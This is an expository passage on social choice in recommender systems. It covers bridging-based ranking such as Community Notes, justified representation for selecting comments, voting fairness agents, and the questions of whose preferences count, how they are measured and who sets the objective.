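| Post | Approvals among the 900 | Approvals among the 100 | Total | Lowest approval rate |
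|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 | 10 | 820 | 10% |
| B | 450 | 50 | 500 | 50% |

Counting approvals ranks A first, while bridging ranks B first, although 320 fewer people approve of B. Bridging is maximin with groups in place of people and approval rates in place of utilities. It therefore requires a list of groups but no judgement about how much any one person gains. An approval from the smaller camp moves that camp's rate nine times as much as an approval from the larger camp moves its own. Bridging protects the less satisfied group but not the least satisfied person, since someone who dislikes everything that both camps approve of gets nothing.

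### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, which adds context to misleading posts on X. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X displays a note if enough people with different points of view find it helpful. X also releases the code and the ratings so that others can check the results.

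The system does not ask anyone about their politics. It fits a small matrix factorisation model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is how generous rater u is, and iₙ is the note's own helpfulness score. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the model estimates from who agrees with whom. An ordinary recommender would use the product fᵤ × fₙ to find people who will like an item. Community Notes uses it to separate out the support a note gets because of its viewpoint, and then judges the note mainly by what remains, iₙ.

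For example, suppose the raters are equally generous, their viewpoints are all +1 or −1, and μ is 0.2. Ninety people from the first side and ten from the second rate two notes. The first note averages 0.9 on one side and 0.1 on the other. The second averages 0.7 on both. If we ignore the penalties used in training, the model fits these averages exactly:

| Note | Average of all ratings | iₙ | fₙ |
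|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first note has the higher average only because more of its supporters rated it. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X's main model shows a note only if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks. Only the second note can therefore appear. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) adds that a note with a score of −0.08 or lower counts as not helpful, while notes in between wait for more ratings.

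This is less strict than max-min agreement, because in this example the score depends on the midpoint between the sides. A note that averages 1.0 on one side and 0.4 on the other would also score 0.5. Strong support from one side can make up for lukewarm support from the other, as long as fₙ stays within its limits.

### Waiting for more votes

Training also penalises large values of iₙ, to stop X from publishing notes on the strength of a few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works like nine extra ratings that contribute nothing. If a note has k ratings, and they exceed what the rest of the model predicts by r on average, then

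iₙ = r × k / (k + 9)

With r = 0.5, a note scores only 0.26 after ten ratings and needs 36 to reach 0.40. If the 37th rating is also favourable but exceeds the prediction by just 0.2, the score falls to 0.396 and the note misses the threshold. This seems perverse, but it can happen under any rule based on averages, because a favourable rating still lowers the average if it is below it.

Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Earlier studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes reduce resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, but that they tended to appear after about 80% of a post's engagement was over.

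A low publication rate is not a fault if most notes are bad, but some notes go unpublished because they have too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed every check in the main model except the threshold for iₙ, and a third of them would have cleared it with more ratings like those they already had. Many will never clear it, since 44% of the older notes in that third received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

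Laprevotte's alternative compares each note with notes that X has already published. A note qualifies if, on each side, it has at least as much support, no more opposition and at least as many raters as five earlier notes, subject to a few safeguards. Once a note qualifies, another supporting rating cannot disqualify it. Extra support on one side also cannot make up for a shortfall on the other, because the note has to meet every condition on both sides.

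In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not. When X asked randomly chosen users to rate notes, 86% of their ratings of these additional notes were favourable, compared with 91% for the notes X had published. Used on top of X's system, the new rule would make it harder for hostile raters to block a note but easier for supporters to get one published. Five established accounts acting together got 18% of the notes they tried to promote published, up from 4%.

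### Which disagreement to bridge

A single scale of viewpoints can represent only one kind of disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the model to 213 million ratings and found that a second scale clearly improved its predictions, while a third added almost nothing. They interpret the first scale as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news.

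They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people on the first scale. X had published 72% of those that also caused the least disagreement on the second scale, but only 12% of those that caused the most. Adding the second scale to X's model would not get the divisive notes published, because their helpfulness scores are low with or without it. X would have to decide whether a note must bridge both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or just one, which would be more lenient.

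The bridging requirement also affects which subjects get notes. X published 27% of notes about scams, but only 6% to 7% of those about immigration, elections, and Israel and Gaza. Some of the gap may reflect worse notes on the political subjects, but requiring agreement also slows publication on subjects that divide people.

A welfare function could account for the harm of leaving a false claim uncorrected. If a false medical claim is spreading, that harm may justify publishing a note that one side dislikes. The formula for iₙ does not include harm, so a note on a dangerous claim needs the same score as one on a doctored holiday photo. This spares X from having to estimate harms, and its critics would dispute any estimates it made.

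Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that "common ground" has no agreed definition. They base theirs on the *proportional veto core*, a concept from voting theory under which any group of voters can block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the electorate.

### A guarantee for large groups

Bridging selects items that suit both sides. When a platform picks several items, such as the comments to highlight under an article, it can instead include different items for different groups. *Justified representation* is a minimum standard for doing so. Suppose n users each approve some of the available items and the platform selects k items. The selection satisfies justified representation if, in every group of at least n/k users who all approve some item in common, at least one member approves a selected item.

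The threshold is n/k because k items divided equally among n users would give one item to every n/k of them. For example, six users approve the following comments, and the platform can highlight three:

| Comment | Approved by |
|---|---|
| a | Users 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| b | Users 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| c | Users 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| d | Users 5 and 6 |

The three most approved comments are a, b and c, but users 5 and 6 approve none of them. Since n/k is 2 and both users approve d, this selection fails the condition. Replacing c with d satisfies the condition and gives every user at least one comment they approve, but reduces the total number of approvals from 12 to 10.

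The condition mentions only one member of each group, but it is stronger than this suggests because it also applies to every subgroup that is large enough. An equivalent test is to remove everyone who approves a selected item and check that no item has n/k or more supporters among those who remain. In this example, at most one of four users who agree on a comment could be left without a selected comment they approve.

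Justified representation is only a minimum, though. If six users each approved a different comment and three comments were chosen, any three would satisfy it, and half the users would get nothing. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, give the example of 60 people who approve ten items and 40 who approve ten others. Choosing the ten most approved items gives the 40 nothing. Nine items for the 60 and one for the 40 would satisfy justified representation, whereas a proportional split would be six and four. Researchers have proposed stronger conditions, but Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, prove that two of them cannot be optimised efficiently in general unless P = NP.

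### What the guarantee costs

A platform can combine justified representation with any score by choosing the set of k items with the highest total score among the sets that satisfy the condition. Revel and colleagues define the *price* of the condition as the highest total possible without it divided by the highest total possible with it. In the example with six users, where the score is the number of approvals, the price is 12/10, or 1.2.

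The price of justified representation can be much higher when the score is bridging. In another of their examples, a platform selects three of five comments for two camps of six users each. Each camp has one popular comment that nobody in the other camp supports, so both comments score 0. The other three comments are all supported by the same two users, one from each camp, and score 1/6 each. Bridging selects those three, so ten of the twelve users get no comment they support. Justified representation requires both popular comments, which cuts the total score from 1/2 to 1/6, a price of 3.

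Revel and colleagues prove that the price of bridging can reach k but cannot exceed it. The price is much lower if users fall into a few groups, each with a comment that all its members approve. With g groups, the platform can use g places to represent everybody and fill the rest with the highest-scoring comments, so the price is at most k/(k − g), or 1.6 for eight comments and three groups.

They tested this on ten questions about campus protests from Remesh, a service on which people answer in their own words and vote on each other's answers. For each question they selected eight answers by three different scores, with and without the condition:

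| Score | Questions that satisfied the condition anyway | Users with nothing, without the condition | Users with nothing, with the condition | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 30% | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate among left, centre and right | 50% | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective's rating of the text | 100% | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

For the first two scores, a loss of about 5% in the total cut the number of users with nothing by more than two thirds. The price in the last row was avoidable. The top eight answers by Perspective's ratings already satisfied the condition for every question, so the true price was 1. The extra 0.18 came from the fast approximate method, which picks answers to represent people before using the score. A platform could check the top eight first and change them only if they fail the condition.

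Each participant had voted on only a few answers, and a model predicted the rest of their votes. Revel and colleagues suspect that the model may have predicted more agreement with longer answers, which Perspective also rates highly. That could explain why Perspective represented voters best even though it ignores votes.

In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared more rules on six Remesh questions. They included a stricter condition, *balanced* justified representation, which assigns each user to a selected opinion so that every selected opinion represents about the same number of people. Their own method is also designed to avoid selecting opinions with nearly identical patterns of votes.

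No rule was best at everything. On the two most controversial questions, when only two or three opinions could be selected, rules built around representation left the fewest people without a selected opinion they approved of, and the paper's own method usually did best. Bridging came next. Choosing the most approved opinions did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse, because the most popular opinions tended to appeal to the same people. Bridging found the opinions with the broadest support, as expected, but it requires information about people's politics, which justified representation does not. The results were similar for a citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom, but nobody in either test saw the selections, so it is unclear whether they would improve a discussion.

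Justified representation, unlike a welfare total, does not depend on how much people gain from an item. If users 5 and 6 only mildly approve of d and the other four would badly miss c, replacing c with d may sharply reduce total welfare. But the condition is often consistent with maximising a welfare function with diminishing returns. Suppose a user's first approved comment is worth 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Then a, b and c give a total of 7.3, while a, b and d give 8.

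### Fairness concerns as voters

Some voting rules offer minorities no protection. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (Cissé and Mouhoub, 2026) found that Borda-based rules recommended no female authors in a test on data about computer science researchers. One remedy is to give the neglected interest its own vote.

*Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová and colleagues, 2024) does this with a system called SCRUF-D. Each fairness concern has a software agent with three functions. The first measures how fairly recent recommendations have treated the group the agent represents. A score of 1 means they have met the agent's target. The second measures how well the agent suits a particular user, based on how often that user has liked items from the group. The third ranks the items.

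When a user arrives, an *allocation* step decides which agents may vote. Aird and colleagues compared three methods:

- *Least Fair* picks the agent whose group has fared worst, whoever the user is.
- *Lottery* picks one agent at random, with better odds for agents that are further from their target and suit the user better.
- *Weighted* admits every agent that is below its target and uses the lottery's odds as voting weights.

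Suppose an agent for poorly funded countries has a fairness of 0.4 and a compatibility with the user of 0.5, while an agent for large loans has a fairness of 0.8 and a compatibility of 1. Least Fair picks the first agent. If the shortfall (1 minus fairness) is not raised to a power, the lottery weights each agent by its shortfall times the square of its compatibility. The weights are 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for the first agent and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for the second, so the agent for large loans has a 57% chance of being chosen.

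An *aggregation* step then combines the agents' rankings with the recommender's. One version uses the Borda count, which also arose as a by-product of training on comparisons, and gives the recommender 60% of the weight. Suppose the recommender ranks four loans a, b, c, d, and a single agent, which represents only d and has the other 40%, ranks them d, a, b, c. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last, a gets 2.6, b gets 1.6, d gets 1.2 and c gets 0.6, so the agent's vote moves d from fourth place to third.

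The second method, *Copeland*, compares items in pairs and ranks them by how many comparisons they win. The third, *Rescoring*, adds a bonus to the recommender's predicted scores for items the agent represents, so it is not strictly a voting rule. If items a, b, c and d score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 and d receives a weighted bonus of 0.2, d rises to 0.65 and takes second place. If d had scored 0.2, it would have stayed last. The Borda count treats both cases alike because it uses only the order of the items, which is the same whether d scores slightly below b or far below it.

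Aird and colleagues tested every combination on two datasets. One recorded the choices of 4,005 lenders on a microlending site, with agents for large loans, poorly funded countries and poorly funded sectors. The other contained film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users, with agents for films by women, films not in English and films from before 1990.

| | Microlending | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Smallest gain in fairness, accuracy fairly well preserved | Less fair but more accurate |
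| Copeland | Fairer than Borda | Between the other two overall, with targets almost fully met |
| Rescoring | Over 0.9 out of 1 for fairness, with no noticeable loss of accuracy | Best combination of the two |
| Lottery and Weighted | Similar results | Lottery loses more accuracy |

Least Fair achieved high fairness on the lending data but was less accurate, because it does not account for what the user likes. Promoting large loans makes sense for lenders who often fund them.

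The success of Rescoring on both datasets counts against relying on rankings alone. When a recommender already predicts how much each user will like each item, discarding those predictions makes it harder to find items that help a neglected group without making the recommendations much worse for the user. The case for rankings is stronger when the scores come from different people or systems and have no common scale.

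The agents do not represent anyone's welfare directly. The sectors agent, for instance, has a target of 20% of recommended loans coming from poorly funded sectors. It votes when the share is below that target and stops once the share reaches it, whether or not borrowers in those sectors have more to gain than lenders have to lose. Aird and colleagues admit that they chose the measures without consulting the people concerned. The 60% weight for the recommender also sets a trade-off between lenders and borrowers, although a visible one.

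*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) gives that visibility as its main reason for using votes when language models act for different stakeholders. The models could negotiate instead, but a negotiation is hard to trace and may favour whichever agent speaks first or argues best. The paper also cites research in which mediation by a language model sometimes favoured marginalised groups, while voting tended to serve overall utility. A designer who chooses votes for their transparency may therefore still need to write protection for those groups into the voting rule.

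## Who counts, and what aggregation cannot decide

Every method so far, from adding utilities to giving fairness concerns a vote, needs someone to supply a list of stakeholders, some information about what each wants, and a set of options before any calculation can begin. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers cannot leave ethical decisions to society by telling a system to follow society's combined view, because there is no single combined view. The result depends on *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how the designer finds out what they are) and *aggregation* (how the designer combines them). Stray and colleagues add that it also depends on what people vote on.

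Baum also argues that the procedure cannot make these decisions itself. A group can vote on who gets a vote, but someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

If Baum is right, designers cannot use social choice to avoid taking an ethical position. A second reason for using it is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This reason is weaker but still holds, because a vote can limit how far designers impose their own views. A third reason is that many people together may judge better than one, but calling their judgment "better" requires a standard that does not come from their own views.

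### Standing

Suppose a travel app starts to recommend a quiet beach. A thousand visitors gain 3 units of welfare each, while 200 residents, none of whom use the app, lose 20 each because of the crowds. Total welfare rises by 3,000 if only users count, but falls by 1,000 if residents count too. Maximin would not help the residents either if the calculation leaves out their utilities.

Advertisers raise a similar problem. Suppose an advert persuades a customer to switch brands, which moves 5 in profit from a rival to the advertiser. Leaving aside any benefit to the customer, the advert adds 5 to welfare if the platform counts only its own advertisers, and nothing if it also counts the rival.

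Counting the platform's own profit can also change the result. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* quotes a rare public acknowledgement by Spotify that the cost of content, or whether the company can make money from it, may influence recommendations. Suppose one playlist is worth 100 to listeners and 10 to the company, and another is worth 96 and 16. The first is better for listeners, but the second has the higher total, 112 compared with 110.

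Profit should arguably count, since owners and staff are people too and a service that loses money may close. But the company already controls the policy, and Bachmann and colleagues leave the developer off their list of stakeholders for that reason. A designer could also require the service to cover its costs and give no weight to profit beyond that. The first playlist would then win if 10 is enough to cover those costs.

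Some stakeholders cannot easily speak for themselves. For example, when a recommender suggests children's books to teachers, the teachers choose what the children will read. Baum discusses using proxies for future generations and others whom nobody can survey, but someone has to pick the proxies, and different proxies may give different answers.

The policy can also change who has standing. If nine users each have a utility of 6 and a tenth has 1, the average is 5.5. If the tenth leaves, the average among current users rises to 6, although nobody is better off. A platform can prevent this by fixing the list of people before it compares policies. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* warns more generally that people could bias the result by changing who belongs to the society.

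### Measurement

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 US college students about TikTok and Instagram. They first measured how much money users would want for deactivating their own accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They later asked whether students would prefer that all participating students at their university deactivate, and how much that was worth to them.

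| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Average amount non-users would pay for others to leave | $65 | $39 |
| Users who preferred everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users who preferred others to leave | 83% | 56% |

The average user gains from both apps by the first measure, which compares using an app with being left out while others use it, but loses by the second, which compares using it with being at a university where hardly anyone does. Bursztyn and colleagues regard the second comparison as the right one for judging whether an app's existence benefits people. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying.

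For Instagram, the result also depends on how one combines the answers. Everyone leaving is the better outcome if one adds up the amounts, but 54% of users would vote to keep the app. If non-users could vote too, and made up more than 40% of voters, the majority would vote for everyone to leave.

These figures are not precise estimates for the whole population. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study, and the mass deactivation never took place because the researchers could not recruit enough students. The amounts also depend on how much money people have. But the students were not hostile to phone apps in general, since they still placed a positive value on map apps when asked about everyone giving them up.

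The weight people give to the future is even harder to measure. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which estimated discount rates ranged from −6% a year to infinity, partly because the studies used different methods. Suppose a comedy clip is worth 3 tonight and a language lesson is worth 4 in a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the lesson is worth 3.6 today, more than the clip, but at 50% it is worth only 2.7. A designer could choose the method that seems to give the better result, but this requires the kind of ethical judgement the measurement was supposed to replace.

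### Whose votes weigh more

Online communities often give moderators special powers. Suppose a forum with 100 members, ten of them moderators, votes on whether to keep a post at the top of the page. Sixty ordinary members vote in favour, while the other 30 and all the moderators vote against. The post stays by 60 to 40 if every vote counts once, but comes down by 70 to 60 if each moderator's vote counts four times.

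If the same people take the same sides on the voting rule, a vote cannot settle which rule to use, because the forum will keep whichever rule it starts with. A proposal to return to equal votes fails by 70 to 60 under the weighted rule, and a proposal to give moderators four votes each fails by 60 to 40 under equal votes.

One reason to give people unequal weights is that moderators may recognise spam that others miss. Another, which Bachmann and colleagues note, is that people whom a system affects more may deserve more consideration. Unequal weights can also arise by accident. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to use obscenities because a small group of Twitter users talked to it repeatedly, although many other people did not want it to. Baum thinks that giving each person one vote might have worked better, but also warns that equal votes can let a majority override a minority's interests.

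### What is on the menu

Now suppose a platform lets 100 users vote for one of three feeds:

| Number of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Engagement | Friends | Chronological |
| 35 | Friends | Chronological | Engagement |
| 25 | Chronological | Friends | Engagement |

The engagement feed wins with 40 votes. If the platform leaves out the chronological feed, the 25 people who voted for it switch to the friends feed, which then wins by 60 to 40. A company that prefers the engagement feed therefore has a reason to offer all three.

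A sum of utilities does not have this problem, because leaving out a losing option does not change anyone's utility for the others. But it ranks only the policies that someone has proposed. If a company compares two feeds with totals of 500 and 540, it will choose the second, even if a third feed that the company left out for carrying no adverts would have scored 600. The company may also leave out the option of having no recommender at all. Bachmann and colleagues treat whether to build a system as the first collective decision in developing AI, before anyone collects data or trains a model.

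How outcomes are described also limits the choice of policy. If the platform records only what happens inside the app, a user's lost sleep cannot count against a policy.

### Rights as limits and rights as weights

Stray and colleagues suggest that designers may need to include rights that other people's preferences cannot infringe. Designers can treat a right as a constraint and rule out policies that violate it before comparing totals, or they can keep all the policies and give violations a large negative weight in the total.

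Weighting a person's loss more heavily and imposing a constraint can lead to different decisions when many people each gain a little. Suppose a video reveals a private person's medical diagnosis. The patient loses 1,000, and each viewer gains 0.01 from watching. If the designer counts the patient's loss ten times, it contributes −10,000, which the gains of a million viewers cancel out. With two million viewers, the weighted total is positive, so the system should show the video. A heavier weight only raises the number of viewers needed, whereas a constraint rules out the video however many people want to see it.

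A constraint differs from even an infinite weight. Suppose that publishing one patient's record would expose a clinic worker and prevent that worker from leaking two others. A designer who gives privacy violations infinite weight would publish the record, because one violation is fewer than two. A constraint on what the platform itself may do would forbid publishing it.

Weights have the advantage of allowing exceptions when the stakes are high, for instance if revealing a diagnosis would warn people about a dangerous infection. Constraints can have exceptions too, but someone has to write them. Constraints also need a limit on acceptable risk, because almost any video might reveal something private. If a platform allows a one-in-a-million chance of a violation per recommendation and makes a billion recommendations a day, it can expect up to a thousand violations daily. Choosing that limit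 means trading privacy against usefulness, which the constraint was meant to avoid.

Rights can also conflict. A woman may want to tell the story of her marriage, while her former husband wants to keep his illness private. If her freedom of expression and his privacy are both absolute, no policy satisfies both. Baum describes the same problem with *protected values*, which people refuse to trade against anything else. Two people may hold opposing protected values, each with infinite strength. A designer can cap the strength of everyone's values, but this misrepresents people who hold protected ones.

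Users could vote on the list of rights, but a majority could then remove a right that protects a minority from the majority. Harsanyi proposed excluding hostile preferences, but adding up welfare cannot determine which preferences to exclude either.

### Stating the trade-offs

One reply is that a welfare function exposes trade-offs the designer would make anyway, which is the reason Boutilier and colleagues give for using one. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ranking without a welfare function is neutral. For example, a travel app that ranks beaches by predicted bookings gives residents a weight of zero, which is also a position on who counts. Baum similarly accepts that designers who choose an ethical view without consulting society still have to decide who counts.

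Stating the function also lets people see which disagreements matter. In the beach example, the recommendation raises total welfare only if a unit of loss to residents counts less than three quarters as much as a unit of gain to visitors. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on whether it is below that threshold.

But stating a trade-off does not give anyone the authority to impose it. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this in a section called "The Elephant in the Room", asking who should help shape the social welfare function and who should make the final decision. They add that Arrow's theorem rules out any universal function based on indisputable principles.

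### Letting users choose

Another answer is to let users decide for themselves. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that users overwhelmingly want more control, but most existing tools only remove content. On Bluesky, services such as Skyfeed and Graze let people build their own feeds using criteria such as topics, keywords and authors.

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, offer users a choice of values. They collected 145 values from six published lists, dropped those that a language model could not identify in a single post, and merged those that overlapped. This left 78, including wisdom, humour and equality. A user of their browser extension can raise or lower posts on X that express a value, with a strength of up to 1. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each chosen value, from 0 to 2, and the post's score is

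s = r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + … + rₖwₖ

where r is the rating, w is the user's weight and k is the number of chosen values.

Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people, 10 of whom preferred the full library of values to a single list. The researchers then ran an experiment with 257 people, 44 of whom had the full library. In that group, 61.5% of the values were used by fewer than half of the people, which suggests that one set of values would not suit everyone.

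In the experiment, people who had only a single list gave equality an average weight of 0.50, but those with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the larger library let people be more precise, for example by choosing compassion or broad-mindedness instead. That is plausible, but it means that a user's weight for equality depends on which other values are available. Kolluri and colleagues also acknowledge that the five values on the first screen may have influenced people's choices.

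Users choose the weights in Alexandria, but not the formula that combines them. Suppose someone gives wisdom and humour a weight of 1 and offensive content a weight of −1, the lowest possible. A post that strongly expresses all three scores 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, while an inoffensive post with a little humour scores 1. The offensive post ranks higher, so the user cannot set a firm limit on offensiveness. Nor can the user ask for diversity across the whole feed, because the library includes only values that a single post can express. The extension also works with batches of about 70 posts that X has already selected for engagement.

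Most people may never make these choices, since Stray and colleagues report that no more than a few percent of users touch most recommender controls. Whoever sets the defaults therefore decides for nearly everyone else. Satisfaction is weak evidence that controls work, because one study they cite found that people were happier with controls that had random effects. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* notes that adding settings gives users finer control but can make the trade-offs harder to judge.

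The main gap in this reply is that a feed can affect people who did not choose it. Visitors can choose to see quiet beaches, but their choice does not settle how much the residents' losses should count. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people may choose values that fit their politics and see fewer opposing views, which could polarise society further. They also leave open whether the library should be governed by a steering committee or by anyone who follows a few rules.

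### Letting an assembly choose

An assembly could consider effects on people who never use the system. Bachmann and colleagues propose that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could decide how much weight each stakeholder group gets. Stray and colleagues also mention juries of users, but consider such methods underdeveloped. Members of an assembly can hear from residents, question the company's forecasts and change their minds, which a slider in an app does not allow.

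If an assembly's members are elected, voters can replace them, but well-organised groups may dominate the election. Random selection avoids campaigning but can miss small groups. A randomly selected assembly of 150 people has about a 47% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.5% of the population. Reserving a seat for that group would ensure it is included, but someone has to decide which groups get reserved seats.

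Someone also has to decide how to divide the other seats. Suppose an app has 90 million users in one country and a million in each of ten others. The large country gets 90% of the seats if they are proportional to users, but only about 9% if every country gets the same number. If the organisers draw members only from users, the beach's residents have no seat under either method.

The assembly also needs a rule for its own decisions. For numerical thresholds, Bachmann and colleagues suggest methods based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme proposals, as in the example of five users with a shared feed. That is a good reason to use the median, but the assembly cannot justify choosing the median by using the median.

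An assembly can still be worthwhile, because a company that lets it choose the objective gives up some power, even if the company chose the first members and wrote the first agenda. The company gives up more if the assembly can add options, including switching the recommender off, and change the rules for selecting its successors. People without a seat must also live with the result, so they need a way to challenge it, and someone other than the company should hear their complaints.
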